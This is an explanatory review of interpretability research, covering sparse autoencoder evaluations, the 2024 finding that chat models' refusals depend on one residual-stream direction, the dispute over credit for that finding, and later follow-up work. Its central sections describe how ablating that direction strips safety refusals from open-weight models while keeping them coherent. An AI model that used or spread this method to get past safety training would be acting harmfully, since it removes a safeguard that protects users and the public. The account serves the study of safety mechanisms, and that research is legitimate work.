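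The most awkward result came from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The usual quality measures were broadly similar for random and trained networks, at several model sizes and across layers.

One likely reason is that the text itself has patterns. Even a random network gives each word a different vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "Tuesday" and easy to describe accurately. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, though the directions in trained networks may still be meaningful.

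### Tests on practical tasks in 2025

Researchers then asked whether sparse autoencoders helped with tasks that people could already do by other methods. In AxBench, which also tested steering vectors, the autoencoders were not competitive at steering a model or detecting concepts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025). They chose conditions where an autoencoder should help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but had no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

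In March 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced on the Alignment Forum that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful requests, but a simple linear probe did better, particularly on kinds of request missing from the probe's training data. The team's conclusion is more persuasive because it had invested heavily in the method.

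These tests favour the older methods in one respect, because all of the tasks supplied the labelled examples that a probe needs. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can still point researchers to a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Measuring how often they do this is much harder than measuring accuracy on a known task.

The 2022 result on artificial data still holds, as does the later finding that dictionary directions are easier to describe than neurons. Superposition is still a plausible explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things. The claim that an autoencoder recovers the features a language model uses is unproven, and the results on random networks removed some of the evidence for it. The method has fewer practical uses than its supporters expected in 2023. Researchers can use it to get ideas about what to look for inside a model, but once they know what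 they want to detect, a linear probe is usually better.

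## April 2024: the refusal direction and the dispute in the comments

On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They applied the averaging technique from research on steering vectors to chat models' refusals of harmful requests, and concluded that refusal depends mainly on one direction in the residual stream. By the next day, they had revised the post because of an argument in the comments about whether the result was new.

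The project came out of MATS, the training programme where Rumbelow and Watkins had studied glitch tokens. Neel Nanda supervised it with Wes Gurnee. Andy Arditi discovered the main effect, and he and Oscar Obeso ran all the experiments in the post. Aaquib Syed ran some earlier tests. They described the post as a preview of a paper they were still writing.

### From a circuit to a single feature

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Arditi and Obeso wanted to know what happens inside the model when it refuses. They first looked for a circuit, a set of neurons and attention heads that work together, as Nanda had done for modular addition.

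One of their methods was activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the reply changes. If copying an attention head's output from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse a harmless one, that head probably helps cause refusal. In one version of Llama 2, copying the outputs of just six attention heads at a single token was enough to make the model refuse. But the researchers had only a rough outline of a circuit, and they learned little from it about how refusal works.

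In a footnote, they suggested that fine-tuning mostly adjusts circuits a model already has. They assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, so it made sense to them in hindsight that looking for a circuit had not got them far. That assumption was too strong, because base models often refuse too. A few months later, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy guessed that base models had picked this up from the many people on the internet who write that they can't help.

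Arditi and colleagues then looked for a feature instead of a circuit. They supposed that many kinds of harmful request produce the same feature partway through the model, and that this feature makes the model refuse. If so, adding the feature to a harmless request should cause a refusal, and suppressing it on a harmful request should prevent one.

Nanda, who appears to have written a later review of the post, recalled this as a fallback idea of Arditi's. Nanda had not expected it to attract much attention because he thought it was already standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions.

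### Measuring the direction

To find the feature, the researchers ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream each time, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

An invented example with two dimensions and four requests shows the calculation.

| Request | Activation | Component along (0.6, 0.8) |
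|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (6, 1) | 4.4 |
| Harmful B | (8, 1) | 5.6 |
| Harmless A | (5, −3) | 0.6 |
| Harmless B | (3, −3) | −0.6 |

The harmful requests average (7, 1) and the harmless ones average (4, −3), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the harmful requests average 5 and the harmless ones average 0. As with steering vectors, averaging cancels differences between individual requests, such as their topics.

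Averaging does not remove a consistent difference between the two sets of requests. The harmful requests came from datasets that researchers had built to test safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. If the harmful requests were also shorter or more bluntly worded, r would partly reflect length or wording, as the formality direction in the earlier invented example tracked long words.

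One commenter read an entire collection of harmful requests and found a few items that didn't belong, including advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi. Such items have little effect. If one in 20 of the "harmful" requests is an ordinary harmless one, the refusal vector r becomes about 5% shorter but still points the same way.

Arditi and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. This direction alone separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched r. They overstated this result when they called it strong evidence that models represent refusal in one dimension. The contrast between two groups of prompts is likely to be the largest source of variation whether or not the model uses it to decide what to refuse. To learn about refusal itself, the researchers had to change the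 activations.

### Making models refuse harmless requests

For this test, they gave the models 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca and, for each one, raised the activation's component along the direction to the average for harmful requests. In the example above, Harmless A has a component of 0.6 and the harmful average is 5. Adding 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) moves Harmless A from (5, −3) to about (7.6, 0.5), where its component is 5.

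A reader asked whether adding the same amount every time would be much less effective. Arditi replied that the results were about the same, because the component is close to zero on most harmless prompts. In the example, adding all of r moves Harmless A to (8, 1), where the component is 5.6 instead of 5.

With this change, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to name five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This measure is crude because a model can apologise and then comply, or refuse without using a stock phrase.

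Arditi and colleagues found the result unsurprising. Andy Zou and colleagues had already added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by eight percentage points. A commenter thought the new effect looked far larger. Arditi explained that the intervention was fairly strong because it applied to every token, including those the model was writing. The larger effect may therefore come from the strength of the intervention as much as from a better direction.

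Conversely, suppressing the direction largely stopped refusal in the open-weight chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The two results make a much stronger case than either alone. Adding the direction shows that it can cause refusal, though many other disturbances might do the same, and suppressing it shows that the models rely on it. The word "single" in the title is still a slight exaggeration. One reader estimated that between 2% and 7% of refusals remained, and asked whether a second direction might explain them.

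### What the authors left open

They called it the refusal direction for convenience but did not claim to know what it represents. They said it might stand for harm, danger or something that people cannot interpret. They also did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. They had found it by subtracting averages, a very simple method, and thought a better method might find a cleaner direction. They did not promise that the finding would hold for future models, which might be larger or fine-tuned differently.

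The direction's meaning is uncertain because of how it was measured. A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so any difference between the two sets could reflect either the harmfulness of the requests or the model's refusal. Separating these explanations requires cases where only one applies, such as a harmful request that the model answers.

Zou and colleagues had run a test of this kind. They used directions in Vicuna's activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless, with about 90% accuracy. The accuracy stayed at about 90% when they added text that made the model comply, so the model still represented the requests as harmful even though it no longer refused them. A co-author of the refusal post, replying to a question, reported a similar preliminary finding that base models seemed to have a feature for harm already and that fine-tuning seemed to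 connect it to refusal.

The authors also argued that publishing the result created no new risk, because other researchers had shown that anyone could cheaply undo the safety training of an open-weight model. Nanda later wrote that he had underestimated how many people would want an easier method, though he still doubted publication had made much difference to what was available.

### Whether the result was new

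Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, comments on the forum as Dan H. He posted a message from Zou, his co-author on *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper about reading and changing concepts inside a model. Zou said that section 6.2 of that paper "shows exactly this". He also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository, in which a change along a similar direction made a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

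Arditi replied that section 6.2 used only one model, and that its classification experiment showed the direction tracked harm, not refusal, as Zou and colleagues had themselves concluded. Its other experiment made the model refuse more often, and Arditi agreed that his group's version of that test was not novel. The group's main result was making models refuse less often while still writing coherently, which section 6.2 did not discuss. He had not known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model and was not reported in the paper. His group had tried something similar, but it had not worked consistently. He said he would like to see a fuller comparison and offered to discuss it on a call.

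Hendrycks and Zou answered that the new post's title claimed only that a single direction mediates refusal, and that they had been the first to support that claim by moving a model along a direction and seeing its refusals rise or fall. They considered the two groups' interventions versions of the same mathematical operation. They had also tried the newer version, and used it elsewhere in their paper to remove concepts, but found no substantial benefit for getting past refusals. They pointed out that Arditi had spoken with Zou about their work months earlier, and Nanda with Hendrycks. Arditi had said that his group examined section 6.2 carefully before writing the post, which made the missing citation look worse. Hendrycks and Zou wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, although they allowed that standards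 for a blog post are weaker.

Nina Rimsky, lead author of the Llama 2 steering paper, defended the new post. She had written an earlier forum post about steering a model away from refusal, which as far as she knew was the first work of its kind, but her method had made the model too incoherent to be useful. She thought the main advances over both her own work and *Representation Engineering* were that the effect was nearly complete, that it did much less damage to the models' other abilities, and that it held in many models. She also credited the authors with comparing different ways of measuring the direction and finding that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests worked best.

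Zou's side said her list was inaccurate because they had also used harmful and harmless requests, shown that their models stayed coherent, and tested their general approach on many models. Rimsky asked whether they had done all this for refusal in particular. She knew from her own attempts that it is easy to make a model refuse somewhat more or less often but hard to stop it refusing altogether. Her published experiments on Llama 2 support this. Steering changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal but did not reliably change its behavior in open-ended answers.

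Rimsky said she was not in the research group, but she had guided Arditi and Obeso's earlier project on refusal, and Arditi had thanked her for reviewing the post. She later became a co-author of the conference version, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

| Claim | *Representation Engineering* (2023) | Refusal post (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| A direction separates harmful from harmless requests | Yes, in one model | Yes, in several families of models |
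| Adding the direction increases refusal | Yes, by eight points on harmless prompts | Yes, apparently by much more |
| Suppressing the direction stops refusal | One prompt on one model, outside the paper | 100 requests on each of many models |
| The model remains coherent | Yes, according to its authors | Examples, with measurements planned |

On this evidence, "exactly this" was wrong, because the paper did not contain the post's main result, which is in the third row of the table. One successful prompt suggests that an effect may exist, but it cannot show that the effect is reliable or that it occurs in other models. Hendrycks and Zou were right that their paper was the closest earlier work, and that the post did not make clear enough how much of it was already known.

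Conmy, who knew all the authors but had not worked on the project, came to a similar view. He thought the discussion was sad because each side assumed the other was acting in bad faith. He wrote that Hendrycks and Zou had improved the post and deserved acknowledgement for it, and that the authors had handled credit poorly until somebody pushed them. But he rejected the accusation of plagiarism, because extending an experiment to new set-ups and larger models is original work.

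### The edits

The authors added a related-work section on 28 April, the day after publishing the post. They wrote that their test on harmless requests overlaps significantly with section 6.2 of the paper by Zou and colleagues, who did not report the converse result. They also credited earlier work on finding directions by subtracting averages, including the papers by Turner and Rimsky. A reader pointed out that the new section grouped one paper with those that changed a model's activations, although that paper only read them. Arditi corrected the mistake.

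The post had also contained a "Citing this work" section, which the authors removed to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. In a note dated 29 April, Arditi apologised for leaving out related work, which he said they had always planned to include in the paper. He still rejected the claim that the two works were the same.

Hendrycks also edited his opening comment after Arditi had answered it, adding "This should be cited" to the end without marking the change. Later readers would have thought that Arditi had written several paragraphs to resist a simple request for a citation, when he had been answering a claim that his group had duplicated someone else's work. Arditi added a note on 30 April to explain this, and called the request itself highly reasonable.

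Conmy, who had heard about the change from the authors, thought Hendrycks had made it in bad faith. That is hard to establish, because Hendrycks labelled several other edits in the same thread and may have been careless with this one. After Nanda agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage would settle the matter.

### Requests for more evidence

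Other commenters were more concerned with whether the models still worked properly than with credit. A fall in refusals is weak evidence that the intervention worked, because a model that produces nonsense also stops refusing. One commenter wanted scores on standard tests before and after the intervention, because researchers can too easily fool themselves with a few good examples. The same commenter doubted that *Representation Engineering* had provided such scores either.

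Arditi agreed and said the paper would include measurements on web text, chat text and standard tests. He pointed out that the post already had a rough check, because the researchers had counted refusals and also used a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful. A model that only repeated the word "turtle" would count as not refusing, but its replies would also count as harmless. A fall in both refusals and harmless replies therefore meant that the model was still producing meaningful text. This check rules out complete breakdown, but it would not detect a model that had become somewhat worse at reasoning or remembering facts.

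One reader tried to measure the damage with a quick perplexity test on Llama 3 8B. The original model scored 9.75 and a modified copy scored 9.22, which would mean the copy predicted text slightly better. But the reader had stored the original at lower numerical precision, which also raises perplexity. Another commenter warned that this model is unusually sensitive to reduced precision and that only copies stored in the same way can be compared. The test found no sign of serious damage but could not rule it out.

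Another reader reproduced the finding on several models but had a lot of trouble with the Llama 3 family. The authors had tested two Llama 3 models themselves, so the difficulty may have come from details of the set-up.

Some readers questioned the work's purpose. One was disappointed that people worried about catastrophic risk treated refusals as a safety problem, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned with that user. Nanda replied that this was interpretability research and only indirectly safety research. The group had wanted to test their techniques by seeing whether they could use knowledge of a model's internals to achieve anything on a real task. He said tentatively that they had succeeded, though less than he would have liked.

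A sceptic answered that the result did not make the techniques more believable, because it was not realistically useful and there were no well-established methods to compare it with. The best reply was that Arditi and colleagues had chosen to study a behaviour many people already cared about, and could have failed. Anyone who instead searches a model for something interpretable will find something, but may learn little about whether the method works in general. The sceptic accepted that this choice made the results slightly better.

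### Whether a post has to cite like a paper

Hendrycks based his complaint on the standards of machine learning conferences, where he had reviewed papers and organised events. He wrote that the missing citation wasn't a big deal if LessWrong was a place for rough drafts, but he objected to people asking for citations to a post that did not cite the work it most resembled. If the field accepted this, he argued, researchers could claim ideas by posting their notes every day, and everyone else would feel pressure to do the same. He added that forum users ganged up on him nearly every time he raised academic standards. His comment in this thread had quickly fallen to a score of −18.

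Rimsky thought people should be free to post research updates without thoroughly reviewing the literature. So many papers and posts about steering had come out around the same time that a complete list would have been a lot of work. She agreed that a paper on refusal should cite *Representation Engineering*.

In another forum discussion of the same issue, one participant argued that readers can link to missing work in the comments. Another replied that a related-work section puts the comparisons in one place, where a busy reader can quickly see whether a result is new. The refusal thread supports both points. Commenters supplied the missing work within a day, but until the authors added a summary to the post, readers had to go through a long quarrel to find out what was new.

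The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested, since both accepted that rough posts can be incomplete but papers should not be. Rimsky's argument is a good defence of authors who have missed something. It works less well for authors who had read the closest paper, compared it with their own results and decided that the two were different, because they could have told readers so in a sentence or two.

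Hendrycks's compromise has a weakness too. Removing "Citing this work" made it clear that the post was informal, but it could not stop readers from treating the post as the source of the idea. In the later review, Nanda wrote that he often meets people who think the refusal paper introduced steering vectors. He said its authors had "accidentally claimed some credit" for the wider finding that concepts are often single directions, which many readers had first come across in their work.

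## June 2024 to 2026: the refusal paper at NeurIPS and later tests

On 17 June 2024, seven weeks after the forum post, Arditi and colleagues released their promised paper as a preprint, marked "Under review". An ICML workshop accepted it that year, and so did the main NeurIPS conference. The final text went up on arXiv on 30 October. The June version, released before NeurIPS finished its review, already contained most of the evidence that commenters had asked for.

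| | April post | June preprint | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authors chose the direction | By how well ablating it reduced refusal | Also by whether adding it caused refusal, and by side effects | The same, with scores for the candidates |
| Damage to other abilities | A rough check | Standard tests on 13 models | Kept |
| Principal component analysis | "Strong evidence" for one dimension | Dropped | Dropped |
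| What the direction represents | Perhaps harm or danger | No caveat | Caveat restored |
| Llama 2's system prompt | Not discussed | Its wording explains an anomaly | Its wording alone does not |

### Choosing the direction

Subtracting averages gives many candidate directions, because researchers can do it at every layer and at each token of the fixed text that a chat model's software inserts between the user's request and the reply. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and at least five such tokens, which makes at least 160 candidates. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* used whichever candidate best suppressed refusal when ablated. A direction could be chosen for a bad reason, for example because ablating it disrupted the model so badly that it no longer produced recognisable refusals.

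In the preprint, Arditi and colleagues added three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that usually open a refusal. To test that possibility further, they asked an altered copy of Llama 3 8B to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did.

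The researchers chose each direction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, then tested it on other requests. The separate test matters because the best of 160 candidates on so few requests will have scored well partly by luck, which does not carry over to new requests.

The evidence was also stronger for some models than for others. The authors scored each chosen direction by adding it during harmless requests and averaging the log-odds that the reply would begin like a refusal. A score of 0 means even odds. Gemma 2B scored 6.7, or a probability of about 99.9%, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.13, or about 53%, and only just qualified. The score depends only on the first token of the reply, so it may understate the effect.

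### Effects on other abilities

In April, a commenter had asked for standard test scores before and after the intervention. Arditi and colleagues ran six tests on all 13 models. Three of them were MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects; GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems; and TruthfulQA, which has questions that tempt people into repeating popular falsehoods. The results for the largest model in each family were as follows, with the original score first:

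| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and lost two points on MMLU. Yi 34B also had small but statistically significant losses on two tests. The claim that ablation does little damage is therefore fair for most of the models, but not for Qwen 7B.

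All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA after ablation, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. If ablation made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 falling would be one in 8,192, though the true chance is somewhat higher because the models are related. The authors attributed the drop to the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

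Their own example suggests that the direction may also contribute to a model's willingness to contradict its user, though one example is weak evidence. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B didn't refuse, but answered that the premise was wrong. The altered copy went along with the premise and offered reasons for a cover-up.

The preprint also measured how much ablation degrades the model, which a reader had tried to estimate in the comments using copies of Llama 3 8B stored at different precisions. On a large sample of web text, ablation raised the model's loss from 2.348 to 2.362, increasing perplexity by about 1.4%. Subtracting the whole refusal vector instead raised perplexity by about 13%.

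The earlier invented example shows why subtraction does more harm. Harmless A had a component of 0.6 along the direction. Ablation removes only that 0.6, and it has a large effect only when the component is large. Subtracting the full vector, whose length was 5, takes the component to −4.4, far from anything the later layers would normally receive.

### Evidence about what the direction represents

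In the post, the authors had declined to say whether the direction represented refusal, harm or something else. The preprint reported three experiments that bear on this question.

The first experiment used Qwen 1.8B and a string of text that stops the model refusing. Arditi and colleagues ran the model on 128 harmful requests alone, with that string added, and with random strings of the same length added. The activations' component along the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and for those with random strings. With the special string, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The requests were equally harmful in every run, so in this model the direction seems to track whether the model will refuse.

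Zou and colleagues had found the opposite in Vicuna, where their harmfulness direction still identified harmful requests after the model had stopped refusing them. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the two groups had measured different directions.

This experiment also partly explained how the model computes the direction. The authors identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to it. On ordinary harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the special string was present, they attended to the string instead, and their contributions shrank. The authors studied only one string and one small model, and said they had not fully explained the mechanism.

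In the second experiment, harmful requests also produced a large component along the refusal direction in the base models of four chat models from three families. Arditi's group concluded that fine-tuning uses a direction that already exists. That is plausible, but base models often refuse too, contrary to what the group assumed, so the direction in a base model could represent harm, an existing tendency to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

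In the third, the authors gave the altered Llama 3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should accept. It rejected the same three as the original model, although its reasons made little sense. The authors thought the model might have trouble understanding its own new behaviour. Ablation may instead have removed the refusal but left the model's judgement of the requests largely intact. One prompt is not enough to show which explanation is right, but later research supports the second.

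### Changes in the October version

The most informative change the paper made between June and October was to scale back a claim. In the June tests, ablation had much less effect on Llama 2 models when they ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. The effect on Qwen models depended much less on the system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues first guessed that the difference came from the wording of the system prompts. Llama 2's prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. A model that had lost its own tendency to refuse could still follow an instruction not to help. By October they had run further tests and reported that the prompt's content alone did not explain the difference.

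This correction affects the main claim, that a single direction controls refusal. According to the June explanation, the remaining refusals came from ordinary instruction-following, so they did not count against that claim. Without that explanation, it is possible that Llama 2 has another route to refusal, which its system prompt activates and ablating the direction does not fully block.

The October version also restored the caveat that the direction's meaning is unclear, which the authors had raised in the April post but left out of the preprint's list of four limitations. It also added more related work, scores for the candidate directions and details of the chat templates.

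It is hard to say how much of this came from peer review. In the final version, the authors thank the anonymous reviewers but do not connect them with any particular change. A reviewer could easily have asked for the system-prompt tests, since in June the authors had offered a guess where they could have run an experiment. The authors could equally have decided to run the tests themselves, since they had said in April that they were working on more rigorous evaluations.

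The dispute over credit had a limited effect on the June preprint. The preprint cited *Representation Engineering* several times, described its work on harmfulness, and credited Nina Rimsky with first proposing the search for a linear refusal direction. In the earlier post, the authors had said it was unsurprising that they could make models refuse harmless requests, and had cited an earlier figure by Zou and colleagues. The preprint, however, presented the same experiment as half of its main result and did not cite the figure.

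### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their direction was necessary for refusal, because models rarely refused without it, and sufficient, because adding it made them refuse. Neither property makes a direction unique, as the authors acknowledged when they called the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

A small example shows how several directions can pass both tests. Suppose a toy model adds the two coordinates of an activation and refuses if the total is above 4.5. Harmful requests average (4, 3), for a total of 7, and harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference between the averages has length 5 and points along (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the effect of ablating each of several directions on harmful requests, and of adding 5 times each direction to harmless ones.

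| Direction | Total for harmful requests after ablation | Total for harmless requests after addition | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 6.7 | 1 | No |

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also pass, even though they are at right angles to each other, and so does every direction between them. Someone who tested only the original direction would see refusal vanish and might conclude that nothing else was involved.

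In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They used gradient-based training, instead of subtracting averages, to search for directions that met the two conditions and had little effect on harmless requests. They found several such directions in the same model, and whole regions of them, which they called concept cones.

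A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative multipliers. In the toy model, all the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a two-dimensional cone. The multipliers cannot be negative because the opposite of a direction that causes refusal should discourage it. A full plane includes the opposite of every direction in it, so its directions could not all cause refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues reported cones with up to five dimensions.

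They also pointed out that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Later layers mix everything in the residual stream, so ablating one direction early on can change how strongly the other appears later. When that happens, the two may be stages of one mechanism. They therefore set a stricter standard, requiring that ablating either direction leave the other's presence in the activations about the same throughout the network. Some refusal directions met this standard, and the group concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

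This refutes the strongest reading of "single", that each model has exactly one direction that controls refusal. It is weaker evidence against the reading that refusal depends on a single decision, which several signals may feed into. The toy model has a two-dimensional cone but bases its decision on one number, the sum of the coordinates. Real models could also combine several independent signals in one later decision. A model has to choose a first word for its reply, so the signals must come together somewhere.

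The averaging method would tend to hide this structure. If harmful requests raise several signals at once, the difference between the averages is a blend of them, and ablating the blend can weaken them all. The original experiment's result would look the same whether the model had one signal or several that usually rise together.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the refusal direction represents. The original datasets could not be used to answer this, because the refusal paper's authors had filtered out harmful requests that the models seemed likely to answer and harmless ones they seemed likely to refuse. Chat models sometimes refuse an innocent request that sounds alarming, or answer a harmful one that doesn't, and Zhao and colleagues studied these cases.

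They compared the activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token before the reply, mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Steering along the resulting harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

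The finding helps explain the earlier conflict with Zou and colleagues, since a direction for harmfulness can stay active while the refusal direction becomes less active. It is also consistent with the altered Llama 3 model still sorting requests as the original did.

On the whole, the work by Zhao and colleagues supports the name "refusal direction". Arditi's group searched only the tokens after the request, and for nine of the 13 models they selected the last one, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. For both Llama 3 models and Yi 6B, however, the selected token was five places from the end, closer to the request. The directions for those three models may contain more information about harmfulness than the others, in which case the 13 "refusal directions" do not all represent quite the same thing. The ablation results alone cannot show whether this is so, because a model that no longer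 detects harm may also stop refusing.

### How much of the claim still stands

Readers reproduced the effect within days of the post, and later researchers have started from the original direction even when they disagreed about what it meant. The models remained coherent in capability tests but scored slightly and consistently lower on TruthfulQA, a drop that still has not been thoroughly explained.

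Later tests support a weaker version of the paper's explanation. One direction is enough to control most refusals in the models tested, and it is more closely tied to refusal than to harmfulness, at least when researchers measured it just before the reply. Other directions also work, and several mechanisms may contribute to this one, so "A single direction can mediate refusal" would have been a more accurate title.

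The finding is well established for the open-weight chat models of 2023 and early 2024 but less certain for other models. The authors tested five model families and warned that the result might not extend to larger or proprietary models. In a later review under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda wrote that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the name of an adapted version of the technique in their titles. This suggests that the technique works on many newer models, but a model's name is weaker evidence than a controlled test, and the adaptations may differ from the original.

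*Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, concerns whether refusal in small models depends on one direction or on a handful of directions, the "low-rank" account. Outsiders usually cannot run the experiment on the largest models of 2026 because the weights are private.

### Nanda's view of the reception

Nanda had expected little interest in the result of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which he thought was close to standard wisdom. In his review of the paper, he called it probably one of the most influential he had supervised. It had more than 400 citations, the most of any MATS paper he had supervised, and had inspired at least some research at all the leading AI companies. One of his favourite follow-ups was a paper from Meta on protecting models against the paper's technique.

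All this surprised Nanda. For a time, when he asked people what had drawn them into mechanistic interpretability, this paper was a common answer. He had judged the result by how much it would tell specialists, and his expectation was reasonable by that measure. But many of the people who took it up were new to the field. For them, seeing a familiar behaviour depend so heavily on one direction was a striking introduction to an idea that specialists took for granted.

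## What peer review changed, and what it left to others

All five findings were presented at peer-reviewed conferences, although the original steering method seems to have been presented only through a successor. Reviewers may have prompted some changes between post and paper, but most changes with a known origin came from co-authors, commenters or new research groups.

| Finding | Post | Preprint | Acceptance | Who wrote the paper | Main change | Who prompted it |
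|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition circuit | Aug 2022 | Jan 2023 | ICLR 2023 | Both authors of the post and three others | Progress measures replaced phase changes as the main claim | A new co-author, Steinhardt |
| Sparse autoencoders | Dec 2022 | Sep 2023 | ICLR 2024 | A new team, with one of the post's authors supervising | The main question became whether people can describe the directions | The new team |
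| Glitch tokens | Feb 2023 | 2024 | EMNLP 2024 | Two researchers with no part in the post | A general audit method and better evidence for the cause | The new authors |
| Steering vectors | May 2023 | Aug 2023 | ACL 2024, for the successor | Turner's group; Rimsky's group, including Turner, for the successor | Turner's group dropped its claim to state-of-the-art results | Stronger rival methods, perhaps through reviewers |
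| Refusal direction | Apr 2024 | Jun 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | The post's authors, with Rimsky | Tests of other abilities, and a weaker claim about Llama 2 | Commenters wanted the ability tests, which the authors had planned; unknown for Llama 2 |

Peer reviewers can find errors in a paper, make the authors run more experiments, compare the work with earlier research, and give it standing among people who cannot judge it themselves. For these findings, there is good evidence that acceptance gave the work standing, circumstantial evidence that reviewers prompted experiments, and almost no evidence that they found errors.

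### Errors and extra experiments

Readers, the authors themselves and later research groups found most of the errors whose finder is known. Readers spotted a wrong word in the grokking post and an oddity in the sparse autoencoder loss, and Rumbelow and Watkins corrected their own claim about glitch-token embeddings.

The larger mistakes took longer to find because finding them required new experiments. Zhong and colleagues had to train a second kind of network to find the Pizza algorithm, and Wollschläger and colleagues needed a new search method to find more refusal directions. A reviewer with only a paper's text is unlikely to make such discoveries.

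Reviewers could have caught some other problems by reading. One was the ICLR paper's claim that weight decay is necessary for grokking, which conflicted with the original grokking paper. The reviewers either missed the conflict or did not think it mattered enough to insist on a change.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a trial at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. That is a very poor result, though reviewers may be better at spotting other kinds of flaw. ICML 2026 required reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not the appendices, where interpretability papers often put the details of their experiments.

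There is better evidence that reviewers prompted extra experiments. Two changes in the table look like answers to a reviewer's objection. Arditi and colleagues tested their explanation for the Llama 2 results and found it insufficient, and Turner and colleagues withdrew their state-of-the-art claim after comparing activation addition with newer methods. Both changes appeared around the time of conference review, and both reduced what the researchers claimed. Commenters on the posts had not asked for either change.

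But the timing would look the same if the authors had decided on the experiments themselves. A conference can also improve a paper before review, because authors who expect unsympathetic reviewers have a reason to add controls. Nanda's account of the ICLR paper fits this explanation.

### Earlier work and legitimacy

The clearest evidence suggests that commenters were better than reviewers at relating work to earlier research. Commenters on the refusal post identified the closest earlier work within a day. Under the sparse autoencoder post, an Anthropic researcher disclosed that the company was doing similar work, which no reviewer could have found by searching the literature.

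This service depends on the right person seeing the post. Hendrycks had co-written the missing paper, so he was unusually likely to notice the omission. A post with fewer readers might have kept the same gap for years. Conferences assign reviewers to every paper, however obscure, and reviewers, unlike commenters, can insist on a citation. The final refusal paper discusses more related work than the June preprint did, and reviewers may have requested some of it, but the authors had already cited the paper at the centre of the dispute by then.

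Acceptance clearly helped with legitimacy, as Nanda said of the modular-addition paper. With glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo won the award, while the original posters, Rumbelow and Watkins, gained standing only through citations.

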